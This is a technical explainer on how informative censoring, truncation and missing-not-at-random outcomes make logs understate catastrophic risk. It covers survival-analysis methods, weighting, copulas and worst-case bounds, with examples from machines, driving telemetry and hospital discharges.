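# Learning what is catastrophic from records that leave catastrophes out

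## How a log can lose its worst outcomes

In machine learning, a log is a record of situations, the actions that people or machines took in them, and the outcomes that followed. Hospital databases are logs, and so are the files that self-driving cars and AI agents write as they work. Engineers can use a log to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as whether to brake or whether to raise a dose. Offline learning means training a policy from a log alone, without further trials.

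Engineers use offline learning where trials are dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that cannot safely crash thousands of times and a medical system that cannot try arbitrary treatments. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a driving company that has to extract a policy from logs of human driving because it cannot send a possibly unsafe controller back onto the road to gather better data.

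A catastrophe is an outcome whose harm outweighs ordinary gains and that either ends the run (one drive, one flight, one task) or can't be undone. To avoid catastrophes, a policy has to learn which situations and actions lead to them, but logs tend to be least informative about this. Sometimes people stop a run before the catastrophe happens, or the catastrophe destroys the recorder. In other cases, nobody fills in the outcome, or nobody has yet tried the action that would cause the catastrophe.

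The same gaps affect off-policy evaluation, which uses a log produced by one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. The simplest method reweights the runs in the log. Suppose the log holds 1,000 runs in which the old policy braked 900 times and swerved 100 times, with 9 bad outcomes after braking and 5 after swerving. The new policy would brake half the time and swerve half the time. Each swerving run then counts five times (50% divided by 10%) and each braking run about 0.56 times (50% divided by 90%), which gives an estimate of 30 bad outcomes per 1,000 runs, compared with 14 in the log. This works only if the old policy sometimes swerved and the log accurately records how those runs ended.

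### A thousand runs

Suppose that machines of one type enter the same risky state 1,000 times. Without intervention, 200 of these runs would end in the machine's destruction, so the true risk is 20%. A supervisor stops 500 of the runs, including 150 of the 200 that would have ended in destruction. The other 500 continue, and 50 of them end in destruction. In 40 of those 50, the machine's records are destroyed too.

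| What happened | Runs | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped; would have ended in destruction | 150 | A stopped run |
| Stopped; would have finished safely | 350 | A stopped run |
| Continued; finished safely | 450 | A safe finish |
| Continued; destruction, record intact | 10 | A destruction |
| Continued; destruction, record lost | 40 | Nothing |

An analyst who computes the rate of destruction among finished runs gets 10 in 460, or 2.2%. The supervisor's choices lowered the rate from 20% to 10%, since 50 of the 500 continuing runs ended badly, and the lost records lowered it further to 2.2%. If the supervisor had chosen which runs continued by tossing a coin, about 100 of the 500 would have ended badly, and the rate among them would have stayed at 20%. The bias comes from the supervisor's skill at spotting trouble, and statisticians call it informative censoring.

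An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a safe finish earns 5 units, a destruction loses 100, and stopping a run earns nothing. Carrying on then gains about 2.7 units per run on average if the risk is 2.2%, but loses 16 if the risk is 20%. A policy trained on the finished runs would learn to carry on in a state where it should stop.

### Four kinds of omission

When the supervisor halts a run, the record is right-censored, which means that observation ended before the event and we know only that the event had not happened by then. Energy companies create such records whenever they replace a part that a monitor has flagged. Shadi, Mirshekali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* that a company that replaces many parts early has fewer examples of parts that ran to failure. Users of AI coding agents also halt runs.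 New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of steps and experienced users in about 9%, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder on a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic.

A right-censored record still contains the situation, the actions up to the halt, and the fact that the machine was intact at that point. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) represents each case by the time observation ended and a marker for whether the event had happened by then. An analyst who ignores the marker and treats the end of observation as the event underestimates survival. If 90% of cases survive past a given date, and observation of 40% of cases stops before that date for unrelated reasons, the naive estimate of survival is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The analyst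 of the thousand runs made the opposite mistake, discarding the stopped runs and underestimating the risk.

If a robot is undamaged when it is stopped, that is only weak evidence that it was safe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that people stop just short of an obstacle. The last state in the log breaks no safety rule, but without the intervention, inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle a moment later.

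A log can record everything about a run except its outcome. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with film ratings in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. Viewers are more likely to rate films they enjoyed, so a log can contain mostly five-star ratings for both comedy and horror, and a policy trained on it may recommend the two genres at random. The log still shows the situation and action for each missing outcome, so an analyst can count how many outcomes are missing. But the analyst cannot tell from the observed data alone whether the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, a condition known as missing not at random. Wang and colleagues say that judging this requires knowledge of the subject and of how the outcomes came to be missing.

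Under truncation, cases of a certain kind never enter the log, and the log does not show that they existed. *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) distinguishes this from censoring, in which one detects an event without learning its value. Under truncation, one does not even know how many cases are missing. The classic examples in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) are the number of species that no naturalist has seen and the number of words that Shakespeare knew. Shadi and colleagues mention an industrial example, a fleet of power transformers that engineers began to monitor in 1980. The data omit every transformer that failed before then.

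After truncation, researchers still have the visible data and may also know the rule that hid the rest. In *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a heart transplant study starts enrolling patients three years late. Everyone who died in the meantime is missing, so a standard model substantially overestimates how long the transplant will last in some patients. The correction divides the likelihood of each case by the probability that such a case would enter the data. This recovers the true effects in the example because the researchers know the rule (survive three years) and can take the general survival curve from an older registry. Zilberstein and colleagues show that the answer can be impossible to determine if the curve must also come from the truncated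 data. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) notes that when the rule is unknown, any method still has to extrapolate from the region with records to the region without them.

A count of the missing cases is useful even when nothing else about them is recorded. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* compares two analyses of timed responses. One uses the number of trials without a response in the time allowed, and the other ignores it. The researchers expected that ignoring the count would make the results slightly less certain but otherwise change little, and simulated data confirmed this. On real data the two analyses differed substantially, and the researchers concluded that the data must violate the assumptions of the underlying model. An analyst without the count has less evidence to counter a wrong assumption.

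A log can also lack coverage, which means that the old policy had no chance of producing some of the situations and actions one wants to learn about, so no run containing them took place. If the old policy in the braking example had never swerved, the weight on a swerving run would be 50% divided by zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard measure of coverage, called C*. For each combination of situation and action, at each stage of a run, one divides how often the best policy would reach it by how often the logging policy did, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy would reach a combination in 20% of its runs and the logging policy reached it in 1%, the ratio is 20. The number of runs that suffices for learning grows in proportion to C*. If the best policy would reach a combination that the logging policy never did, C* is infinite,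 and no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the logging policy.

Older theory required the log to cover every admissible policy, a condition that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as often too restrictive in practice. Newer results require the log to cover only one good policy. That is enough to find a policy that does well, but the analyst can't learn from the log how harmful the untried actions are, only that they are missing from it.

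### Hard cases

The kind of omission can depend on what was recorded outside the log. Suppose a dispatcher listed all 1,000 departures, including the 40 machines that were lost along with their records. Those 40 entries have no matching record in the log, so they are missing outcomes, and the analyst knows how many there are and perhaps what load each machine carried. Without the list, the same losses are a case of truncation, because the log has 960 entries and no visible gap.

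Tesla's crash data illustrate both cases. The company's cars report crashes over the mobile network, but only where there is a signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The data also come largely from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. Tesla therefore does not learn of every crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, even among severe ones, and the unreported crashes are truncated in its telemetry. NHTSA found some of these crashes through other sources, so for the regulator they were known cases with missing data. Reports can also arrive late. The trade site Electrek reports on a later audit of crash reports that reached NHTSA late, which Tesla attributed to a fault in data collection that it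 has since fixed. Until such a report arrives, the regulator cannot tell whether it is late or will never come.

A recorder can also fail partway through the event. The Texas flood of 4 July 2025 stopped the river gauge at Hunt, which gave its last reading at 05:10, when the water stood at 37.52 feet and was still rising. The readings up to then survived, so the peak is right-censored, meaning the log shows only that it was at least that high. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) cites an official estimate of the peak flow, based on high-water marks, of 8,892 cubic metres per second. The previous record, from 1932, was 5,833. Bose and colleagues think the new figure is probably still too low.

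An action may never appear in a log because nobody tried it, which is a lack of coverage, or because people tried it and no record came back, which is truncation. The log looks the same either way, so only someone who knows the history can tell which happened. The difference matters because, with truncation, the action's absence is itself a sign of danger.

Medical researchers also use "truncated" in another sense. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* examines SCORAD, a radiotherapy trial in which patients rated their own health at week 8. These ratings were "truncated" for 38% of one group and 40% of the other because those patients had died, and were missing for a further 26% and 23%. This is not truncation in the statistical sense, because the investigators knew who had died and every patient was still in the data.

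### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger sample collected under the same supervisor and with the same fragile recorders would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate. With 10 destructions in 460 finished runs, the usual 95% interval is about 1.2% to 4.0%. With a hundred times as many runs, the log would contain about 1,000 destructions in 46,000 finished runs, and the interval would shrink to between 2.0% and 2.3%. The true figure of 20% lies outside both intervals.

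Economists would call this a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would settle its value. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated this question from the ordinary uncertainty of small samples. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) quotes him describing the task as finding the "limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect". Missing outcomes are a basic example. *A general theory of identification* (2020) asks whether the recorded outcomes determine the unrecorded ones, and without some further assumption they do not. A bigger sample does not solve the problem, because it brings more missing data along with the new observations, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes.

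A world with a 2.2% risk could yield the same log as the world with a 20% risk. In this second world, there were only 960 runs, and every record survived. The supervisor stopped 500 runs at random, of which about 11 would have ended in destruction. Of the other 460, 450 finished safely and 10 ended in destruction. These counts match the log from the world with the 20% risk, and the two logs would still match if both worlds had a million times as many runs.

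Ordinary scarcity is different because more data can correct the mistakes it causes. Suppose that destruction is rare, one run in 1,000, but that nobody interferes and every record survives. A log of 460 runs will then probably contain no destruction at all (the chance is about 63%), and an analyst would be wrong to take this as proof of safety. But 46,000 runs would include about 46 destructions, enough to put the risk within roughly 30% of its true value. Even small logs give the right estimate when averaged over many of them. In the thousand runs, by contrast, one run in five was headed for destruction.

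A log can have both problems. More runs help with scarcity, but omission requires a different kind of information, such as the dispatcher's list, which would show 1,000 departures in one world and 960 in the other. The list would reveal the 40 lost records but not what the 500 stopped runs would have done, because that depends on how the supervisor chose them.

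## Runs stopped because danger was near

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with right-censored records, such as records of runs that a supervisor stopped. Doctors use it to study how long patients live after treatment, and engineers to study how long parts last.

Every run has an event time, when it would fail if nobody stopped it, and a censoring time, when observation would end if it did not fail. The log records the earlier of the two and which one it was. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event time is later than t. The hazard at time t is the failure rate at that moment among runs that have not yet failed. If 60 machines are running at the start of an hour and 6 fail during it, the hazard is about 10% per hour.

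The usual tool for estimating S(t) from a log with stopped runs is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each failure time, it divides the number of failures, d, by the number of runs under observation just beforehand, n. The estimate of S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t. A stopped run counts towards n until it stops, and after that the runs still going represent it. This works if censoring is independent, meaning that a run stopped at hour 1 had the same prospects as a run still going at hour 1.

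### A hundred runs

Suppose 100 machines start a three-hour task. Fifty are fragile and would fail at hour 2, and the other 50 are sturdy and would finish. At hour 1 a supervisor stops 40 of the fragile machines. The remaining 10 fail at hour 2, and the sturdy ones finish.

At hour 2, 60 machines are under observation and 10 of them fail, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk is 10/60, or 17%. The true risk without the supervisor is 50%. Using the estimate amounts to assuming that about 7 of the 40 stopped machines would have failed, when all 40 would have.

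The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the supervisor stops 40 sturdy machines, perhaps because they have already run well and someone needs the space. Then 50 of the 60 remaining machines fail, and the estimate is 83%. The estimate also depends on how the log codes a stopped run. In every case in the table below, the supervisor stops 40 machines and the true risk is 50%.

| Machines stopped at hour 1 | Stops coded as failures | Stops coded as safe | Stops coded as unknown (Kaplan–Meier) |
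|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fragile | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 20 fragile, 20 sturdy | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 40 sturdy | 90% | 50% | 83% |

Coding stops as failures can err only by overstating the risk, and coding them as safe only by understating it. Coding them as unknown can err in either direction. The 50% in the top row is correct because the supervisor raised no false alarms. With a more nervous supervisor, a team that codes every emergency stop as a failure will train a policy that is too cautious. Filing stopped runs under "no incident" will instead make the policy too bold.

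### Why the log cannot show whether the stops were independent

If the log holds only the times and the markers, an analyst cannot tell from it whether the supervisor was picking out fragile machines. Tsiatis proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975). The paper concerns animals exposed to several causes of death, but the same argument applies when the two "causes" are failing and being stopped.

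Let H(a, b) be the probability that a run's failure time is later than a and its stopping time is later than b. H fully describes how failure and stopping times are related. Tsiatis first works out how much of H the log reveals. The rate at which failures appear in the log at time t equals the rate at which H falls as a increases, measured at a = b = t. The rate of stops equals the rate at which H falls as b increases, measured at the same point. The log therefore shows how H behaves where a and b are equal, but not the chance that a machine stopped at hour 1 would have lasted past hour 2, because that chance depends on H where a and b differ.

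Suppose the log is so large that the analyst knows exactly the rates at which runs fail and are stopped at each moment. Dividing each rate by the share of runs still under observation gives a hazard of failure and a hazard of being stopped. Now imagine a second world in which each run draws its failure time and its stopping time independently, according to these two hazards. At every moment, the share of runs still going and the rates of failures and stops are the same as in the real world, so the two worlds produce the same log. Such a world can be built for any log, so every log is consistent with independent stopping.

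The hundred runs show this, tripled here to avoid fractions. The log has 120 stops at hour 1, 30 failures at hour 2 and 150 safe finishes. In the real world, the 120 stopped machines and the 30 that failed were all fragile, so the true risk was 150 in 300, or 50%. In the second world only 50 machines are fragile, and the supervisor chooses the 120 to stop by drawing lots, which happ

to pick 20 fragile ones. The other 30 fragile machines fail and 150 sturdy ones finish, so the log is the same even though the true risk is only about 17%.

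Researchers often assumed independence, computed the survival curves and were satisfied when the curves reproduced their data. Tsiatis points out that this agreement does not confirm the assumption, because curves computed this way can fit any data. In the paper's example, H(a, b) = exp(−0.1a − 0.2b − δab), where δ sets the strength of the dependence. The true chance of surviving past time 5 is 61% for any δ, but an analyst who assumed independence would get 47% if δ were 0.02 and 17% if δ were 0.1. These estimates are too low because, in this example, the individuals with the best prospects tend to leave observation early.

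The analyst therefore has to bring in information or assumptions from outside these times and markers, or accept a range of answers.

### Weighting the runs that continued

If the log records what the supervisor was looking at, the analyst can use inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. This method weights each run that continued by one divided by the probability that a run of that kind was not stopped, so that it also represents the similar runs that the supervisor stopped.

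Suppose the log records which machines are fragile. Ten of the 50 fragile machines continued, a probability of 20%, so each of those ten counts five times. All the sturdy machines continued, so each counts once. The weighted log has 50 failures and 50 safe finishes, which gives the correct risk of 50%. If the log does not record fragility, the analyst knows only that 60 of the 100 machines continued. Each machine that continued then gets a weight of 1.67, so the weighted log has 16.7 failures and the estimate is still 17%.

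A partial record can leave most of the error uncorrected. Suppose a sensor flags 80% of the fragile machines and 20% of the sturdy ones. The supervisor stops 80% of the fragile machines, flagged or not. Of the 50 flagged machines, 18 continue and 8 fail. Of the 50 unflagged machines, 42 continue and 2 fail. Weighting each group separately gives 8 × 50/18 + 2 × 50/42, or about 25 failures per 100. The sensor is right about four machines in five, but the estimate moves less than a quarter of the way from 17% to the true rate of 50%.

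The method assumes that the log records everything that affected both the decision to stop and the risk of failure. It also needs some runs of every kind to continue. If the supervisor had stopped all 50 fragile machines, the method would have no failed run to weight.

Kubota and colleagues apply these weights to off-policy evaluation, where each run already has a weight for its action, such as the five for swerving in the braking example. Their estimator multiplies the action weight by the censoring weight. If half of the swerving runs are still observed at time t, the censoring weight is two, so each of those runs counts ten times in the estimate of survival at t. Without the censoring weight, the estimate converges to S × G (0.9 × 0.6 in the earlier example), where G is the probability that observation lasts until t.

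These weights make the estimate noisier. Kubota and colleagues show that the variance contains a term S/G − S², where S is the share of cases that survive and G is the share of runs that stay under observation. If 90% of cases survive, this term is 0.09 when nobody stops a run, 0.69 when 60% of runs stay under observation, and 8.19 when only 10% do. To reduce the noise, a second version of their estimator starts from a model's prediction of survival and uses the weighted data to correct it. This version is correct on average if the censoring probabilities are right and either the prediction model or the record of how the old policy chose its actions is right. Statisticians call this double robustness, but it does not protect against wrong censoring probabilities.

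In simulations, Kubota and colleagues varied the log from 500 to 10,000 cases and the share of censored cases from 10% to 50%, with 100 trials of each setting. As the log grew, the error of the weighted estimators fell steadily, but the bias of the unweighted ones stayed high. The team then built a simulated environment from Starbucks app data, in which the "survival time" is how long a customer takes to make a purchase after receiving one of ten types of offer. The two unweighted estimators had mean squared errors of 216.7 and 190.1, and their weighted versions had 11.8 and 10.7.

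The weights made much less difference when the team used the same estimators to choose offers under a budget. The policy from the doubly robust estimator had an average time to purchase of 38.2 with censoring weights and 39.1 without, and results varied between trials by more than that. This is probably because censoring distorted the estimates for all the offers in similar ways, which leaves their ranking mostly intact. The test conditions also favoured the method, because the researchers made censoring depend on customers' demographic features, which were in the log. A supervisor who acts on something the log omits would break the assumption.

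### Assuming how stops and failures are linked

If the log does not record why runs stopped, an analyst can assume how strongly stopping and failing are related, usually with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) describes the copula-graphic estimator, which generalises Kaplan–Meier to any assumed copula of a common type. Under one such copula, the Clayton copula, early failures tend to go with early stops, and a single number, θ, sets how strong the tendency is.

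In the hundred runs, 60% of machines are under observation just before hour 2 and 50% just after it. The Clayton version of the estimator gives S = (1 + 0.5^−θ − 0.6^−θ)^(−1/θ). The table shows the resulting risk next to Kendall's tau, a measure of dependence that is easier to interpret than θ. Tau is the probability that, in a pair of runs, the one with the earlier stopping time also has the earlier failure time, minus the probability that it has the later one.

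| Assumed θ | Kendall's tau | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 49% |

Every row is consistent with the same log, so the analyst has to justify θ with something other than the log. Knowledge of the subject sometimes gives at least the sign of the dependence. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) studies how soon patients return to intensive care, where a patient's death ends the observation. The researchers assume a positive tau because frailty and complications make both death and readmission more likely. This assumption rules out independence and negative dependence but doesn't determine how strong the dependence is.

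Others estimate the dependence from the log by restricting the shape of the curves. Delhelle, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom (2026), in *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates*, allow for a share of cases that never fail, like the sturdy machines. They also separate stops that may depend on the risk from stops caused by the study ending. They prove that the data determine both the dependence and the share that never fails if the failure and stopping times follow certain standard families of curves, such as the log-normal, and the copula comes from a suitable family. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics of each case overcome Tsiatis's result, if those characteristics affect the hazards or the failure times in a specified way.

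These proofs are compatible with Tsiatis's theorem because the independent world that reproduces a given log may need curves of an unusual shape, which a restriction on shape excludes. The estimate of the dependence then comes from fine details of the curves, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about their shape. Lillelund and colleagues warn that such estimates can be unstable in small samples and that some error in the choice of copula is unavoidable. They recommend repeating the analysis with several copulas and strengths of dependence, and reporting whether the conclusions change.

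The copula-graphic estimator also breaks down when the log contains no failures. If the supervisor had stopped all 50 fragile machines, there would be no failure times to enter into the formula, and it would give a risk of 0% for every value of θ, even if we assumed that the supervisor was highly skilled.

### Bounds

An analyst can bound the risk of failure without assuming anything about the stops. The risk of failure by time t is at least the share of runs logged as failing by t. It is at most the share whose observation ended by t for any reason, because the rest were still running. For the hundred runs, the range is 10% to 50%. Coding every stop as safe gives the lower bound, and coding every stop as a failure gives the upper bound. Similar worst-case bounds exist for outcomes that are missing for other reasons.

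Arthur Peterson published these bounds in 1976. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025) note in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* that the bounds are the best possible from the data alone, but generally wide. Their width at time t is the share of runs stopped by then, so adding runs narrows the range only if a smaller share of them are stopped early. Of the methods so far, the bounds best reflect the uncertainty when the supervisor catches every fragile machine, giving a range of 0% to 50% where Kaplan–Meier gives 0%. But they cover only logged runs, so truncated cases can push the true risk outside them.

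Willems and colleagues narrow the range by combining groups of cases. Suppose Peterson's bounds put the risk of failure at 10–20% for machines with a light load, 10–60% with a medium load and 30–40% with a heavy load. If the risk rises in a straight line with load, the medium risk is halfway between the other two, so it must be between 20% and 30%. Their method uses curves more suitable for probabilities. One choice corresponds to the Cox model, a standard regression in which each characteristic multiplies the hazard by some factor. The researchers test each possible value of a factor against the bounds for all groups and keep those that fit. The resulting range holds whatever caused the stops, as long as the assumed curve is right.

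A person who dies of one disease cannot later be recorded as dying of another, and economists have used bounds to deal with this gap in the data. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while the rate from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* argues that the fall in cardiovascular deaths may partly explain why cancer deaths did not decline, because the diseases probably share underlying causes. Since the data do not determine the underlying cancer trend, the paper derives bounds on it.

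A structural model of how runs end can sometimes replace a range with a single answer. Fradi, Helali and Bousselmi (2026), in *Dependent Censoring Based on Geometric Optimization*, mention preventive maintenance and the early withdrawal of risky units as causes of dependent censoring in engineering. In their model, one kind of shock makes a unit fail, another ends observation, and a third does both at once. Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, find that in a model with a shared shock, what an analyst can recover depends on how the log codes simultaneous failures and stops. If it codes them as failures, the analyst can recover the failure curve exactly but can only put bounds on the stopping curve. If it codes them as stops, the reverse is true. If it gives them their own category, the analyst can recover both curves, provided all the shocks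 follow a common clock.

Gueye and colleagues apply the model with the common clock to a trial of 137 patients with advanced lung cancer, 93% of whom had a recorded event. Even with so few censored patients, Kendall's tau between the event and censoring times could be anywhere from 0 to 0.93.

This model links failures and stops only through shocks that cause both at the same instant, so it gives a machine stopped before it fails the same future risk of failure as one that keeps running. For the hundred runs, its estimator gives a risk of about 15%, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure. The model suits a protective switch that trips as a part breaks, but not the skilled supervisor, who sees trouble an hour ahead. For protective switches, adding a separate code for "failed and stopped together" is an easy way to improve a log.

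### Patients discharged to die elsewhere

Hospitals usually stop observing patients when they discharge them. Most patients leave because they have recovered, but some leave because they are dying and go to a hospice or home. Hospitals may record both groups as "discharged alive". *Risk factors for COVID-19 in-hospital mortality in Argentina* notes that studies of Covid deaths in hospital usually use Kaplan–Meier and the Cox model, which treat recovered patients as if their risk of death were similar to that of patients still in hospital.

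In *Informative Censoring*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how treating discharges as censored distorts estimated mortality. They studied 441 Covid patients who received plasma from recovered donors at five New York hospitals in 2020. Death registers and other databases showed that 24.0% had died within 30 days of admission, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 43.1%. The estimate was too high because younger and healthier patients had gone home early, and the method assumed they faced the same risk of death as the much sicker patients who remained.

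Weighting for age, treatments, intubation and other recorded factors brought the estimate down to 22.8%, with a 95% interval of 14.6% to 30.2%. Assuming all the discharged patients were still alive gave 24.6%. The weighted estimate is slightly below the share of patients already known to have died, so it cannot be exactly right for these patients. The censoring also distorted comparisons between groups. Patients over 65 had 3.2 times the hazard of death of those under 45 according to the ordinary Cox model, but 5.4 times after weighting.

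The assumption that discharged patients were alive worked well here because the databases revealed only one further death after final discharge. But Lin and colleagues describe one of the databases as incomplete. They also report that during the surge, hospitals often transferred dying patients to hospices and care homes outside their system and did not always hear of their deaths.

Where such transfers are common, the supervisor of the fragile machines is the better comparison. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a study of models that predict death from discharge notes, reports that 103 of 121 lung-cancer patients discharged to a hospice died within 90 days. The share was between 85% and 91% in nine of the study's 11 groups of cancer patients. Hospice patients were only 1–6% of each group, but they can be a large part of the deaths. *Prevalence,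 Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* reviewed 568 patients who died in one of the hospitals studied or left for a hospice. Of these, 173 went to a hospice, and at least 59 of them died within a week. A log that coded the 173 as survivors would leave out almost a third of the cases the researchers wanted to examine.

These omissions affect how hospitals compare. According to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*, patients with sepsis were more likely to die in hospital at safety-net hospitals than at other hospitals, but no more likely to die within 30 days, possibly because the other hospitals sent more patients to hospices. More than half of the safety-net hospitals that ranked as low performers by in-hospital deaths did not rank as low performers by deaths within 30 days.

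*Electronic Health Records* (2025) warns that models trained on hospital records can inherit this bias if a hospital routinely sends severely ill patients home. The bias is worse for a model that decides whom to discharge, because its choices determine which deaths appear in the log. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) estimates that discharging patients earlier from intensive care would lower deaths in the unit from 6.2% to 3.6% but raise deaths after discharge from 12.9% to 14.4%. If both rates are shares of all patients, more than half of the drop in unit deaths consists of deaths that would happen after discharge instead, but a policy trained only on deaths in the unit would get credit for the whole drop.

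A hospital's log can often be checked against a complete register of deaths. The register shows which discharged patients later died, whatever the reason for their discharge, so no assumption about censoring is needed. Machines that a supervisor stopped have no equivalent register, because the failures the supervisor prevented never happened.

### Scores that reward the wrong model

Informative censoring also affects the scores that researchers use to choose between survival models. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, counted as 1 for survival and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. Researchers usually ignore cases censored before the time of interest and give the others inverse-probability-of-censoring weights.

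One model of the hundred machines predicts the true 50% risk for every machine, and another predicts the Kaplan–Meier figure of 17%. If nobody had stopped any machines, the first model would score better, at 0.25 against 0.36. The actual log doesn't record fragility, so the score gives equal weight to its 10 failures and 50 safe finishes. The first model still scores 0.25, but the second now scores 0.14 because its prediction contains the same error as the weights.

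Lillelund and colleagues propose a Brier score that uses an assumed or estimated copula to fill in an expected failure time for each censored case, and gives less weight to cases censored early. They tested it with five survival models on 12 datasets whose failure and censoring times they had simulated, so they knew each model's true score. Its average error was 12–16% smaller than that of the usual Brier score.

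But the new score was often worse at picking the best models. On records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, the usual score identified at least two of the three best models in 33 of 40 trials, while the new one did so in 13. Lillelund and colleagues suggest that the usual score can still rank models well when censoring distorts all their scores in a similar way, but they warn that its rankings may be unfair when the models handle censoring differently. A team therefore cannot rely on the usual score to decide whether a model built to allow for a skilled supervisor is better than an ordinary one.

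## Outcomes missing because of what they were

A log can be missing any outcome, not only a failure time. With the dispatcher's list, the thousand runs have 460 recorded outcomes (450 safe finishes and 10 destructions) and 540 unknown ones. Those are the outcomes of the 40 machines lost with their records and of the 500 stopped runs, where the unknown is what would have happened without the stop.

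In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that makes data missing. Statisticians still use the three classes of missing data that came out of this work. In the table, Y is the outcome, X is everything else the log records about the case (such as the situation and the action), and R is 1 if the log records the outcome and 0 otherwise.

| Class | Formula | Example |
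|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | P(R = 1 given X, Y) is the same for every case | A storage fault wipes one outcome in 20, whatever happened in the run |
| Missing at random (MAR) | P(R = 1 given X, Y) = P(R = 1 given X) | Heavily loaded machines work where the signal is poor, and the log holds the load |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | P(R = 1 given X, Y) still depends on Y | Destruction usually destroys the recorder too |

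When outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR), the analyst loses precision but the estimates stay right on average. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale with a flat battery, which leaves readings missing regardless of the weights.

In the second class, the overall rate can be wrong but the rate within each group is right. Suppose 500 machines carry heavy loads and have a 30% risk of destruction, and 500 carry light loads and have a 10% risk. The true overall risk is 20%. If the log holds all of the light-load outcomes but only half of the heavy-load ones, it shows 125 destructions in 750 runs, or 17%. Averaging the two group rates gives 20%, as does weighting each recorded run by the inverse of its probability of being recorded, the method used for the stopped runs.

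In the third class, the rates within groups are also wrong. An example is a scale that fails more often on heavy objects.

### Why the log cannot separate the last two classes

Even with the dispatcher's list, two explanations fit the log. In the first, the log records 46% of destructions and 46% of safe finishes, about 12 of the 540 unknown runs were headed for destruction, and the overall risk is 2.2%. In the second, the log records 5% of destructions and 56% of safe finishes, 190 of the 540 unknown runs were headed for destruction, and the overall risk is 20%.

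In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove that for any not-at-random model fitted to incomplete data, there is a missing-at-random model that fits exactly as well but makes different predictions about the missing values. They split the original model into one part that describes the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, and another that describes the missing values given the recorded ones. Only the first part affects the fit, so they keep it and replace the second with the version that holds under missing at random. In the simplest case, this means giving each missing value the distribution seen in similar cases whose value was recorded.

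Researchers sometimes test missing-at-random models against not-at-random models. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the particular not-at-random model it uses is correct, which the data cannot confirm.

A survey covered 2,074 Slovenians a month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia. The government wanted to know what share of people would turn out and vote yes, since it would count staying at home as a no. Many respondents answered "don't know". Two analyses that assumed these answers were missing at random predicted 89.2% and 88.3%, and one that assumed they were missing not at random predicted 78.2%. A family of nine models gave predictions from 74% to 89%, and four of them fitted the survey data perfectly but gave different estimates of the missing answers. The actual share was 88.5%.

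Molenberghs and colleagues conclude that missing at random was a sensible main assumption for this survey. The evidence for this came from the result of the vote, not from the survey itself. There is less reason to expect the assumption to hold for catastrophes, because a catastrophe can destroy the records of it in a way that a voter's opinion does not.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It starts by splitting the risk into a recorded part and an unrecorded part, with Y = 1 for destruction:

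P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 given R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 given R = 0) × P(R = 0)

Every term on the right comes from the log except the risk among the unknown runs, P(Y = 1 given R = 0). If this risk is q, the overall risk is (10/460) × 0.46 + q × 0.54, or 0.01 + 0.54q. Since q is between 0 and 1, the overall risk is between 1% and 55%. Peterson's bounds for stopped runs come from the same reasoning, and in both cases the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing.

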